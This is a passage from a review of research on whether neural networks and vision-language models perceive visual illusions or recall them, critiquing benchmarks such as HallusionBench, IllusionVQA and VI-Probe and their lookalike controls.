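To account for searching 246 combinations of layer and noise level, Ranka and Chopra randomly swapped the labels of the two targets 10,000 times and recorded the largest *d* among all the combinations each time. It exceeded 0.694 in 5 per cent of these trials. The largest value in the real data was 1.75, but it occurred at a noise level they exclude from their main claims because heavy noise creates false differences. The bottleneck's *d* of 0.66 is below 0.694, but it counts as significant because they had chosen three layers in advance and so did not need to correct for searching all of them. Two of those three layers passed the 5 per cent test at light noise.

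### Illusion strength and FLODOG

Ranka and Chopra also drew the Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures at ten strengths. In the best layer for the Ebbinghaus figure, activity rose with strength, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Untrained networks reached about 0.95, but activity rose with strength in some and fell in others.

Making an illusion stronger also changes the picture physically, for example by increasing the size difference between the two sets of surrounding circles. Almost any network's activity will change step by step as the picture does, so the high correlation is not evidence of an illusion. Ranka and Chopra argue that the direction of the change reflects training. A single trained network shows only one direction, so researchers would need to train several from different random starts to see whether the direction is the same in each, as Kirubeswaran and Storrs did with PredNet.

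A closer comparison with human vision used FLODOG, a filter model that predicts how bright each point of a grey picture looks to people. Each filter compares the light at the centre of a small area with the light around it. FLODOG reduces each filter's output where there is a lot of similar activity nearby, then adds the outputs together.

At the best layers, FLODOG's predictions correlated with the network's activity at 0.78 for grey patches on light and dark backgrounds and at 0.70 for the Hermann grid, which resembles the scintillating grid but has no disks. On the colour illusions, the average correlation was −0.02.

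Ranka and Chopra attribute the poor match on the colour illusions to FLODOG, which does not model colour contrast. Their explanation is reasonable, but the study's main result came from the colour illusions, so no measure of human perception supports it. The two high correlations came from other pictures and from the best of many layers. Both FLODOG and the network respond to edges, so researchers should also check how well an untrained network agrees with FLODOG.

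The evidence comparing kinds of training is also mixed. The highest *d* was at least 0.57 in every denoising model and at most 0.49 in the classifiers. Ranka and Chopra conclude that learning to remove noise matters more than a network's design. But on pictures without added noise, the church network reached 0.47 and the classifier ResNet-50 reached 0.44.

### Whether the activity affects the picture

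Ranka and Chopra used *ablation*, setting the activity of chosen channels to zero, to find out which channels carried the difference. Ablating 140 bottleneck channels that responded differently to the two targets reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8 per cent. Ablating random sets of 140 channels reduced it by an average of only 4.7 per cent, so general damage to the network does not explain the larger reduction.

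The researchers had chosen and tested the channels on the same 35 pictures, which exaggerates the effect. When they tested each picture using channels chosen from the other 34, the median reduction was 21.8 per cent, and 32 of the 35 pictures showed some reduction. The channels seem to carry the difference, but they might respond to any change in the surroundings, whether or not it creates an illusion.

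Next, Ranka and Chopra copied the activity produced by an illusion into the network while it processed the matching no-illusion control. If this activity affected the output, the two targets should have become different in the resulting picture, but they did not in any of the four models tested. The researchers call such activity a *perceptual phantom* because it is present inside the network but has no visible effect on the picture.

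One of their own checks weakens this conclusion. In a single denoising step, they added activity over one target that should have changed its brightness, and the picture did not change then either. This suggests that the single-step test could not have detected any effect. In runs of 20 steps, ablating the chosen channels changed the difference between the targets very little, and so did ablating random ones. The church network also has shortcuts that carry fine detail past the bottleneck, so activity in the bottleneck may have little effect on the pixels, whatever it represents.

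Arnold and Gröbner (2026) describe a successful intervention on another network in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. They studied BEiT, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, and showed it dart-shaped figures with the notch hidden. BEiT usually completed them as triangles, consistent with people's preference for shapes without notches. When they reduced the activity of one component in the first layer to 30 per cent, BEiT restored the notch. The bias clearly affects BEiT's output, although it is not an illusion like the others.

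The phantom result is compatible with the shifts that Gomez-Villa and colleagues measured in restored images and in the intermediate pictures of diffusion models. They measured whether the targets came to differ in the picture, by any route through the network. Ranka and Chopra tested whether activity in particular layers caused such a difference, but a shift could also arise in other layers or pass through the shortcuts.

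Ranka and Chopra suggest that the shifts in the intermediate pictures appear because noise destroys the surroundings faster than the targets, but they did not test this. To connect the two findings, researchers would have to measure a shift in one network's pictures, then ablate that same network's illusion-sensitive channels and see whether the shift disappears.

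## Vision-language models questioned about famous illusions

Researchers usually question VLMs about illusions with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of images and questions with an answer key, so they can score many models the same way. But whoever writes the key has to decide in advance which answer to a question about an illusion is right.

### GVIL and the effect of size

Zhang, Pan and colleagues introduced GVIL, an early benchmark of this kind, in *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023). They turned 16 illusions into 100 images and tested 12 models, all tiny by today's standards. In one task, the model had to judge whether two balls were the same colour, first in a plain image and then in one where inducers make identical balls look different. The researchers called it humanlike to answer "same" for the plain image and "different" for the illusion, and no-illusion to answer "same"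 for both. If a model answered "different" for the plain image, it had failed the no-illusion control, and they set the case aside.

On average, 15.6 per cent of cases were humanlike and 35.4 per cent were no-illusion. The other 49 per cent were set aside. Random guessing would give 25, 25 and 50 per cent, so the average model passed the control about as often as it would have by guessing.

In two other tasks, models had to choose the object that matched a description, or the description that matched an object. Each illusion had a flipped copy that reversed the right answer, and a model succeeded only if it matched people's answers on both. Random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and giving the same answer every time would never succeed. The best scores were 14.0 and 11.2 per cent, both below the guessing rate, which suggests that models strongly favoured a default answer.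 Models did better when they had to draw a box around the object, with a best score of 44.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that larger models are closer to human perception. The clearest support came from the Unified-IO family. In the colour and size comparisons, humanlike responses rose from 33 in its smallest version to 142 in its largest, and no-illusion responses fell from 221 to 34. In the LLaVA family, however, the humanlike count fell from 13 to 6 as the model grew. The researchers tested the correlation with size in only two families, with four sizes each, and three of the eight correlations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

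Even a firm trend would have two possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at absorbing patterns from data that people produced, and those data include descriptions of illusions. A further analysis examined attention in the OFA family of models. When asked for "the smaller orange ball", the larger models attended more to the ball that people see as smaller. Without the inducers, attention was nearly even between the two balls. This rules out a general preference for one ball, but not recall, because the figure is no longer recognisable without the inducers.

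### Which answer counts as correct

HallusionBench (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes-or-no questions, including 72 about illusions and 72 about edited copies of them. One question is whether the right orange circle is the same size as the left one. The correct answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the copy, in which the right circle is larger. According to Shahgir and colleagues, most of HallusionBench's illusions derive from GVIL, so the two benchmarks give opposite marks to the same answer on much the same pictures.

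The table shows how researchers have scored two answers to a figure whose targets are equal but look unequal.

| Scoring | "They are the same" | "The left one is bigger" (as it looks) |
|---|---|---|
| GVIL | not humanlike | humanlike |
| HallusionBench | correct | wrong |
| IllusionVQA | correct | wrong |
| Ullman | not humanlike | humanlike |

Ullman also accepted a third answer, that one circle looks bigger but is not. He avoided the words "accurate" and "inaccurate" because it is unclear which applies to a model that reports no grey blobs in a grid where people see them.

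None of these rules is wrong, but a model can follow one only if the question makes clear which answer it should give. IllusionVQA, the benchmark by Shahgir and colleagues, instructed people to choose the option that showed how things "truly are", and to zoom in if necessary, but instructed models only to select the correct option. GPT-4o scored 45.65 per cent on the size illusions without examples and 93.47 per cent with four solved examples. The examples came from the four most common categories, which include size. The model may have learned from them which kind of answer the researchers wanted, or simply that "the same" is often right, without processing the pictures any differently. Watanabe found that two more recent models rarely gave illusory answers when asked for the physical fact but often did when asked how the picture looked.

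### Two readings of a scene

Asking for the physical fact can still leave the question ambiguous if the picture shows a scene. In the IllusionVQA street scene, the cars cover equal areas of the picture, and the answer key lists them as all the same size. But a car twice as far away as another must be twice as wide to cover the same width in a photograph, so a model's answer that the farthest car is the largest is consistent with the perspective but is marked wrong.

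GVIL has the same problem in reverse. One of its pictures shows two people who are equally tall on the page, though one looks taller. If the drawing places that person farther away, a model that reasons about the scene will call that person taller and be counted as humanlike without misjudging any length. The largest models agreed with people most in the perspective category. The problem also arises with colour. GVIL includes a red ship under a blue filter and a blue ship under a red filter, with identical pixels. Calling the first ship "red" correctly describes the ship but not its pixels.

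Shinozaki and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using only flat, abstract drawings.

### Famous figures in the training data

Textbooks and websites also explain flat drawings of classic illusions most often, so a model can answer by recalling an explanation instead of examining the image. In HallusionBench, Guan and colleagues added real grey dots to the Hermann grid, where people normally see illusory ones. GPT-4V, a leading model of 2023, replied that there were no dots and explained the Hermann grid illusion. In another image, it called two orange circles equal both before and after the image was edited. Some questions encouraged recall by naming the illusion, as in "The image shows the famous Chubb illusion."

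Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4V answered 38.37 per cent of the questions about edited images correctly, no better than random answers (39.06 per cent). It scored 79.56 per cent on the easier questions. But only about an eighth of the benchmark concerns illusions, and the rest covers charts, maps, videos and other material.

Ullman points out a difficulty in interpreting HallusionBench's score for illusions. The edited figures are lookalike images, and the benchmark uses them as controls for the originals, so a low combined score could come from failing on either. Consider two imaginary models:

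- One recalls that the targets in famous illusions are equal. It gets all 72 original questions right and all 72 edited ones wrong.
- The other sees the figures as people do. It gets all the originals wrong, because the key holds the physical answer, and all the edited ones right.

Both models score 50 per cent. Both score zero on HallusionBench's stricter measure, which requires a model to answer a question correctly for every version of the image. Only separate scores for originals and edited copies would distinguish the two models.

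Some edits are also hard to interpret without human data. In one figure, the original has a vertical and a horizontal line of equal length, and the edited copy has a shorter vertical line. GPT-4V's answer that the vertical line in the copy looked longer counted as an error. But people tend to overestimate the length of vertical lines, so they might have given the same answer if the change was small enough.

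Shahgir and colleagues tried to reduce recall by asking GPT-4V to describe each candidate image and excluding those it described accurately. This removes some familiar pictures, but it also selects pictures that are difficult for GPT-4V, which biases the comparison between that model and people. A model can also have learned the explanation of a type of illusion even if the particular picture was not in its training data.

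### Hidden pictures, impossible objects and extra fingers

On IllusionVQA, people scored 91.03 per cent and GPT-4V, given four examples, 62.99 per cent. That looks like a large human advantage at understanding illusions. However, only 101 of the 435 questions concern size, angle, colour or circles that look like spirals. Another 134 are about impossible objects, such as an elephant whose legs do not join its body properly, and 45 are about hidden pictures. The category scores allow a separate count:

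| Percentage correct | 101 questions on size, angle, colour and spirals | 334 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 98 |
| GPT-4V, four examples | 74 | 60 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 49 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 84 | 62 |

People did worse than GPT-4V on the classic kinds of illusion, presumably because the illusions fooled them even though they were trying to give the physical answer. They outscored GPT-4V overall only because of the other questions. A model with human-like vision should also lose marks on the classic illusions. The four examples raised GPT-4o's score on the classic illusions by 35 points and lowered it slightly on the other questions.

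Finding a hidden face tests visual search, and noticing an impossible elephant tests knowledge of how objects fit together. Both abilities are worth testing, but neither task involves a target whose apparent size or colour differs from its actual one. HallusionBench uses "visual illusion" even more broadly, as a diagnosis for any misreading of an image, including a misread chart.

### Benchmarks from 2026

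*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions. People averaged 93.30 per cent and the best of more than 20 models, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23 per cent, a gap of 24 points. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers read the models' answers. They used two methods, a fixed text pattern and a second model acting as judge, and averaged the resulting scores. On motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70 per cent with the pattern and 99 per cent with the judge. With the judge alone, its overall average would be about 74 per cent, and the gap about 20 points.

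The table gives the judged scores by category, along with those of GPT-4 Turbo, which received the questions without the images.

| Category | People | Gemini 3 Pro | o4-mini | GPT-4 Turbo, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 100 | 99 | 95 | 88 |
| Geometry and space | 99 | 90 | 97 | 61 |
| Finding the odd one out | 97 | 84 | 27 | 35 |
| General (such as trick photographs) | 91 | 68 | 61 | 25 |
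| Fingers and toes | 87 | 44 | 24 | 3 |
| Colour | 86 | 57 | 28 | 26 |

Gemini 3 Pro was furthest behind people in counting fingers and toes, often in images of hands and feet with the wrong number of them. This task tests whether a model counts or assumes the usual five, and it involves no illusion. The colour category combines the checker shadow with colour-blindness tests, in which the model must read a number made of dots. On geometry, which includes both the classic line figures and impossible objects, o4-mini was within two points of people.

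The scores without images are the most useful control in the study. A typical motion question is "Is the image moving or pulsing?", which a model can answer by inferring that a still image does not move. Hou and colleagues report that the motion score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 79 to 94 per cent when they told it to think step by step, because it reasoned that the image was static. If the pictures really seem to move, people must also have got their perfect score by answering according to the physical fact rather than by what they saw. A low score, such as GPT-4o's 20 per cent, could therefore mean that a model was describing how the pictures look.

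To control for default answers, the VIA-Bench researchers also shuffled the options and reversed some of the yes-or-no questions. But they describe no lookalikes or matched images with the inducers removed, so the scores cannot rule out recall.

Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, tried to avoid famous illusions. Their benchmark, IllusionReasoning, has more than 3,000 questions about 650 real photographs. They kept a photograph only if three annotators' first impressions matched the mistake its uploader had described. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.39 per cent, GPT-5.5 59.22 and Qwen3.5 57.28. Letting models reason before answering had mixed effects. Qwen3.5 rose from 57 to 62 per cent on explaining the cause of an illusion, but fell from 68 to 65 per cent on yes-or-no questions about what was in the picture.

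When Zhao and colleagues asked for a free description, about 30 to 60 per cent of replies favoured neither the illusion nor the truth, often because they left out the misleading part of the scene. A forced choice would have hidden this, since the model would have had to choose one or the other.

Models are less likely to recall these photographs than textbook figures, but the researchers found them by searching the web for real-world optical illusions, and such pictures often appear online with explanations. The study also reports no human score and describes no matched controls. One photograph shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and the model is asked whether a real convertible is present. A model that answers "yes" may have mistaken the painting for a car, or may tend to answer "yes" about any object named in a question. A photograph of the same van without the painting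 would help distinguish these two explanations. A second control photograph, with a real convertible beside the van, would reveal a model that answers "no" because the picture looks like a trick.

A high score can also come from changing the pictures. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, reached 90.48 per cent on a 630-image competition test with Claude Opus 4.6. Their system weakened the inducers, for example by isolating colours or drawing reference lines, then took a majority vote over five answers. This is a good way to get the physically correct answer, but it does not show how the model would respond to the unaltered illusion.

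Matched controls can be generated for a whole benchmark. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes VI-Probe, a framework that produces versions of each illusion without its inducers and versions in which the targets differ by a chosen amount.

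## Lookalike images in which nothing illusory remains

A model that recalls the textbook answer can score half the marks on HallusionBench by getting every famous figure right, even if it gets every edited copy wrong. Ullman made such copies the main test and scored them separately. If a model describes two plainly unequal lines as an illusion, its answer must come from something other than an illusory effect, because the picture contains none.

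### Ten figures and their lookalikes

Ullman used 29 images: ten illusions, a lookalike of each, and a simple control for all but one. Six of the ten illusions were:

| Figure | Question | Illusion | Lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer | Which line is longer? | equal lines look unequal | one line is far longer |
| Ebbinghaus | Which circle is bigger? | equal circles look unequal | one circle is bigger |
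| Grid | Are there small grey squares? | people see grey blobs that are not there | the blobs are there |
| Café wall | Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight? | straight lines look bent | the lines are crooked |
| Duck-rabbit | Is this a rabbit's head or a duck's? | the drawing can be seen as either | an ordinary duck |
| Impossible elephant | How many legs does it have? | the number of legs is unclear | an ordinary elephant |

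The other four were the checker shadow, the Kanizsa triangle, the Cornsweet edge (a gradient makes two areas look different in brightness) and the confetti illusion (circles of the same hue look like balls of different colours).

The controls pair the same question with a much simpler picture. For the Kanizsa figure, for example, the model had to count the triangles in a picture of a single triangle. A control should reveal whether a model calls any two lines equal, because such a model would fail on the Müller-Lyer lookalike without having recognised the figure.

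Ullman tested GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and five other models, which gave free-form replies. He scored each reply 1 if it resembled what a person might say and 0 if it did not. He scored the illusions leniently, giving a model the point if it either reported the illusory appearance or said that the picture was an illusion.

No model matched the pattern expected of people. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised the illusions, but they also treated most of the ten lookalikes as illusions. The other five models had mixed results, closer to those of a system whose answers do not depend on the picture.

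Some of these errors are more informative because of how the questions are worded. "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?" offers only two answers, so a model that calls the lines equal is giving an answer it wasn't offered. If it also calls the difference an optical illusion, poor perception is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had merely failed to detect the difference would not be expected to mention one.

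Ullman then added the phrase "in the following visual illusion" to every question. The three leading models treated all or nearly all of the lookalikes as illusions and did much worse on the controls. The other five changed little. This version is weaker evidence of recall because the added phrase is false for the lookalikes and controls, so a model might compare the lines correctly and still answer according to the user's description.

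### Plain pictures that models called illusions

Even without the added phrase, the three leading models described some of the controls as illusions. Ullman gives the examples of the simple pictures for the café wall, the Cornsweet edge and the checker shadow. He had not expected this result, and concluded that these controls were lookalikes too.

The question might also have prompted the recall. "Which is brighter, the square marked A or the square marked B?" is close to the usual question about the checker shadow, and people seldom ask it about anything else. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the same question about a picture that looks nothing like the checker shadow, such as a photograph of two labelled boxes.

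If a model calls both a lookalike and its control an illusion, it may have judged the lookalike an illusion for some reason other than its resemblance to the famous figure.

The study was small, with one lookalike per figure, so a single reply moved a model's score by ten percentage points. Ullman scored the replies himself and assumed, without testing anyone, that people would give the expected answers. That assumption is safe for lines of very different lengths, and he aimed to show that the phenomenon exists rather than to measure how common it is. Developers have since replaced all the leading models he tested.

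### Separate questions about appearance and fact

Shinozaki and colleagues filled two of these gaps by giving people and models the same questions and offering fixed answers that a computer could score. They drew two versions of each of 15 types of illusion, differing slightly in angle or colour. They also drew a lookalike of each version, then made a copy of every image without the inducers, for a total of 120 images. After testing the images on people, they dropped one type, leaving 14 types and 112 images.

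Each image came with two questions, such as "Which red circle is bigger?" and "Which red circle appears bigger?", and the options were left, right and neither. In an Ebbinghaus illusion, the circles are the same size but one appears bigger, so the right answers are "neither" to the first question and that circle to the second. In its lookalike, one circle is bigger and also appears bigger, so it is the right answer to both.

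GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 illusions (75 per cent), and Claude 3.5 did so for 17 (60.7 per cent). One version of LLaVA-NeXT, a weaker model, did so for two illusions, and another version for none.

The researchers took the most common answer among their 52 participants as the human answer to each question. The resulting human score of 62.5 per cent fits 10 of 16 images and is a poor measure of how often an individual was right. On the other six, the most common answer to the factual question was wrong, as one would expect if the illusion had worked. People often made this mistake with colour illusions, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 tended to get both answers right. Knowing the textbook explanation would be enough to get both right, so the scores do not show that GPT-4o saw the illusions better than people.

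The researchers then examined the lookalikes of the figures that each model had passed. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 3 of 21 lookalikes (14.3 per cent), and Claude 3.5 for none of 17. The most common human answers were right for every lookalike. In the typical failure, a model gave the standard explanation of the Ebbinghaus illusion for two circles of plainly different sizes, saying that the left one appeared bigger but that both were the same size.

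The samples are small. Even if the 21 images were independent, 3 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 36 per cent. The images are not fully independent, because the two versions of each type are nearly identical, and the 21 images could represent as few as 11 types. Still, even 36 per cent is far below the human result.

The models also failed when Shinozaki and colleagues repeated the test with a solved example in the prompt, and again with instructions that led the model through a structured review of its answer. Neither model passed more than three lookalikes in any of these runs. Over all six runs, the two models together passed 11 of 110.

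### Lookalikes with the inducers removed

Testing only the figures that a model had passed makes the results hard to interpret. In most of these illusions the targets are equal, so a model passes only if it calls them equal. A model that always called the targets equal would answer the factual question correctly for those illusions and incorrectly for their lookalikes, even if it recognised none of the figures.

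The versions without inducers can reveal this default. For the Ebbinghaus lookalike, this version is two circles of different sizes, so it works as a real-difference check. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 11 of these 21 images (52.4 per cent), compared with 3 of 21 when the inducers were present. This is consistent with recall, because removing the inducers also removes most of what makes the figure recognisable. Claude 3.5 improved only from 0 to 2 of 17 (11.8 per cent), so the inducers cannot be the main cause of its failures.

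Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to call similar shapes the same, or may not process unusual abstract pictures reliably. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) gives some independent support for the second idea. It reports that versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing the lengths of lines.

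Claude's answers to the two separate questions support the first idea instead. The table shows the number of correct answers, calculated from the published percentages.

| Image | GPT-4o, appearance | GPT-4o, fact | Claude 3.5, appearance | Claude 3.5, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 23 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 19 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Illusion without inducers | 21 of 28 | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
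| Lookalike | 20 of 21 | 3 of 21 | 16 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Lookalike without inducers | 19 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 17 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

When the inducers were absent and the targets really differed, Claude described their appearance correctly every time. When the targets were equal, it usually said that they looked equal. It could therefore detect the difference, yet its answers about whether the targets were actually the same hardly changed. It seems to have defaulted to "same", but only on this factual question.

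The instructions may have encouraged this. Before the factual question, the researchers told the model to answer "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which hints that appearance and fact will differ. The same instruction did not mislead people, but a model might treat it as a sign that the picture is an illusion, much as Ullman's added phrase may have done. Shinozaki and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent evidence that the models reliably distinguish "appears" from "is". Asking only "Which circle is bigger?" about the same images would show how much the instruction contributed.

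So Claude's failures on the lookalikes are poor evidence that it recalled particular figures. The evidence is better for GPT-4o, which got eight more images right without the inducers. The instruction may also have contributed to GPT-4o's errors, since it still got the factual question wrong for 10 of the 21 images without inducers.

### Trap illusions in IllusionBench

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, also includes some lookalikes, which it calls trap illusions. These were made by editing classic figures and account for only 19 of its 1,051 images. More than half of the images are photographs of real scenes that look misleading.

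In one task, models judged statements about the images true or false. GPT-4o was right 76.5 per cent of the time for the classic illusions and 50 per cent for the traps. Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored 50 per cent on the traps. Four weaker models that answered "True" to almost everything scored 52.6 per cent. The human score was 100 per cent, but it came from two people who saw a sample of 200 images, which would have included about four traps if it was proportional.

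The answer key makes GPT-4o's score of 50 per cent hard to interpret. For the true-or-false task, Zhang and colleagues labelled the traps as containing illusions, although they describe one trap as containing none. Under that key, a model that answers from memory gains a mark for agreeing that the picture contains an illusion, but loses one if it then accepts a false statement that the targets are equal. With one statement of each kind per image, it would score about half, as would a model that guessed.

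In another task, the researchers asked the models whether each picture contained an illusion and, if so, why. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 2 against reference descriptions. GPT-4o averaged 1.08 on the classic illusions and exactly 0 on the traps. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.02 and 0.42. In *IllusionBench*, a shorter paper on the same benchmark, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that some leading models have already learnt the classic illusions, so the originals can no longer test their perception.

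Recall probably explains only part of the zero, because GPT-4o also scored low on the benchmark's ordinary pictures. It averaged 0.67 on the 245 pictures without illusions, while Gemini averaged 1.32. GPT-4o apparently tended to report illusions even in pictures that resembled no famous figure, and this tendency alone would lower its score on the traps.

The wording of individual replies is more revealing than these averages. The Jastrow illusion consists of two identical curved shapes, one above the other, and the lower one looks larger. In the edited version, the lower shape is larger. GPT-4o named the Jastrow illusion and said that the shapes were the same size. A general tendency to answer "yes" would not lead it to name the figure and give the textbook explanation. Qwen-VL-Max, another of the models, also said that the shapes were the same size, while Gemini correctly said that they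 differed. The researchers chose to print this one example, so it shows that such recall happens but not how often.

### Testing the pictures on people

Shinozaki and colleagues dropped one type of illusion, the Ponzo figure, which has two equal lines between a pair of converging ones. Only about 15 of the 52 participants saw a difference in length between the equal lines in the researchers' drawing.

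A figure drawn from the description of a famous illusion may not fool anyone. Keeping the Ponzo figure would have made the scoring reward recall. A model that said the two lines looked equal would have been marked wrong even though most people saw them that way, and a model that repeated the textbook description of the illusion would have been marked right.

The failed drawing could have served in a different test. It is arranged like the famous Ponzo illusion, but its equal lines look equal to most people. If a model answers that one line looks longer, the answer may well describe the Ponzo illusion in general instead of this picture.

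The researchers' check was good but incomplete. Participants saw 68 of the 120 images, including 17 of the 30 illusions, so for most types only one of the two versions was tested. Counting only the most common answer also hides how many people disagreed with it.

A more thorough check would measure how strongly each figure affects people. The Working memory and collective cognition lab at Ben-Gurion University developed an online test that does this for the Ebbinghaus, Ponzo and height-width illusions, and tried it in two experiments with 143 and 69 people. The test also measures the smallest size difference a person can detect within each figure, which is useful for designing lookalikes. If the real difference is many times larger than that, a person who looks at the picture should notice it, and the difficulty of the comparison would not explain why a model calls the targets equal.

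### People who know the figures

Some people might also answer a lookalike from memory. Someone who has often seen the checker shadow might glance at an altered version in which the squares really differ and say that they are the same shade. If so, the models' errors would be more like human errors than they seem.

Ullman accepts that this could happen, but replies that such people would look again and realise that something other than their perception had misled them. He sees no reason to want an artificial system to copy the habit. He also finds it unbelievable that people would make this mistake on lookalikes generally, for example by calling the very different lines of his Müller-Lyer lookalike equal.

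Shinozaki and colleagues' results partly support him, since the most common answer was correct for every lookalike. But they did not ask whether participants already knew the illusions, and a minority could have answered from memory without changing the most common answer. A better test of the objection would compare vision scientists with people who have never seen the illusions, showing both groups the images only briefly.

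Even if some experts did fail on the lookalikes, that would not support the claim that the models see illusions. An expert who calls two different squares equal is recalling a fact about another picture, and the lookalikes are meant to detect the same kind of recall in models. The objection does show that people can also answer from recall.

### Recall beyond illusions

Ullman compares his results with an experiment by Williams and Huckle, who gave language models altered versions of well-known written puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, a farmer must take a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river in a small boat, without leaving the wolf alone with the sheep or the sheep alone with the cabbage. In the altered version, the boat can carry everything at once, so there is no puzzle left to solve, but many models still treated it as the original.

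The same thing happens with pictures of familiar objects. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of animals, logos, flags and game boards, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. The five models they tested, all from 2025 and including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, recognised the unaltered subjects and counted their parts correctly. When mammals had an extra leg, the models' average accuracy was 2.5 per cent. Across all the altered images, 75.7 per cent of answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, usually the number that was correct for the unaltered subject.

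The study also included six classic illusions, among them Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo. Half of the 396 images were originals and half were altered to reverse the correct answer. The models scored at chance, as they would by guessing, but Vo and colleagues report that they heavily favoured the well-known answers.

Further tests help to locate the cause. The models' average accuracy almost doubled when the researchers removed the background from altered pictures. The background had apparently prompted the familiar answer, as the inducers seem to have done for GPT-4o in the lookalikes. When the researchers instead added the subject's name to the picture, accuracy on the counting questions fell by two to six percentage points.

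The researchers also tested the models on grids they had invented, in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models often reported the number that the pattern implied for that cell. The models could not have learnt these grids from a textbook, so the rest of a picture can also lead a model to misreport one part of it. An error on a lookalike could have the same cause. The model may expect two similar shapes to be identical even if it knows nothing about the illusion.

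Letting models reason for longer did not solve the problem. Accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40 per cent as the reasoning grew longer, then fell as it grew longer still. This limits how far Ullman's description of a person who looks again and notices the mistake applies to these models.

### Newer models

More recent tests, such as *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, change each figure in steps instead of using a single altered copy. Newer models still make the old error on some lookalikes. Watanabe's set included the Fraser spiral (circles that look like a spiral), the Kanizsa figure, and two motion illusions, Ouchi and Pinna-Brelstaff. For these four, the models gave the illusory answer even to control images that do not produce the illusion in people. Watanabe concludes that models seem to have a second route to the illusory answer, which is recognising the figure, though the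 questions about these figures were yes-or-no, so a preference for one answer might contribute. The model also has to report a motion, a spiral or an illusory surface in these figures rather than compare two targets, which may make recognition more likely to determine the answer.

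## Graded physical changes compared with and without the inducers

When a model calls two unequal lines equal in a lookalike, the inducers may have caused that answer, or the model may be unable to detect a difference of that size. Shinozaki and colleagues tested this by removing the inducers, but they had only 21 such images for GPT-4o, each with one fixed difference. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* uses its VI-Probe framework to make the comparison on a much larger scale, and changes the targets in ten steps.

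VI-Probe covers 27 illusions: 11 of size, 7 of brightness and colour, and 9 of orientation, such as straight lines that look bent. For each illusion, a program draws four kinds of image:

| | With inducers | Without inducers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets equal | illusion | no-illusion control |
| Targets different | lookalike image | real-difference check |

"Equal" here also covers "the same colour", "straight", "parallel" and "aligned", depending on the question, and it is the correct answer for 25 of the 27 illusions. The published percentages fit about 290 illusions, with ten lookalikes for each. The researchers tested 15 models from 2025 in the GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families.

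Each picture came with two opposite questions, such as whether two lines are the same length and whether they differ in length. A model scored only if it answered both correctly, so one that always answers "yes" scores zero and one that guesses scores 25 per cent. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave contradictory answers for 44 per cent of the pairs, for instance by answering "no" to both questions, and GPT-5 did so for 17 per cent.

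This check does not detect a default of "equal", because answering that the lines are the same and that they are not different is consistent. A model with that default gets every illusion right and every lookalike wrong, just like a model that recalls the textbook answer.

### The illusion multiplier

The VI-Probe researchers' main measure is the *illusion multiplier*, *R*. It compares how far accuracy changes between equal and different targets when the inducers are present with how far it changes when they are absent:

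*R* = |illusion − lookalike| / |no-illusion control − real-difference check|

Each term is a model's accuracy on that kind of image, and the researchers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.27 points with the inducers, from 91.72 to 4.45 per cent, and by 44.31 points without them, from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent. The ratio of the first fall to the second, *R*, is 1.97.

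| Percentage correct | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | 91.72 | 67.93 | 45.52 |
| Lookalike | 4.45 | 27.55 | 50.66 |
| Average of these two | 48.09 | 47.74 | 48.09 |
| No-illusion control | 96.55 | 88.97 | 83.79 |
| Real-difference check | 52.24 | 49.17 | 61.55 |
| *R* | 1.97 | 1.01 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 have the same average on the pictures with inducers, but GPT-5 got almost every illusion right and almost every lookalike wrong, while Haiku got about half of each right. Eleven of the 15 models averaged between 46 and 49 per cent. Random guessing would give 25 per cent on paired questions, although the researchers call these models' averages seemingly near-random.

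A consistent model that ignored the targets would average near 50 per cent. If it called them equal in 90 per cent of all pictures, it would score 90 per cent on the illusions and 10 per cent on the lookalikes. If it called them equal half the time, it would score 50 per cent on both. Because the average is the same in both cases, it does not show how often a model answers "equal".

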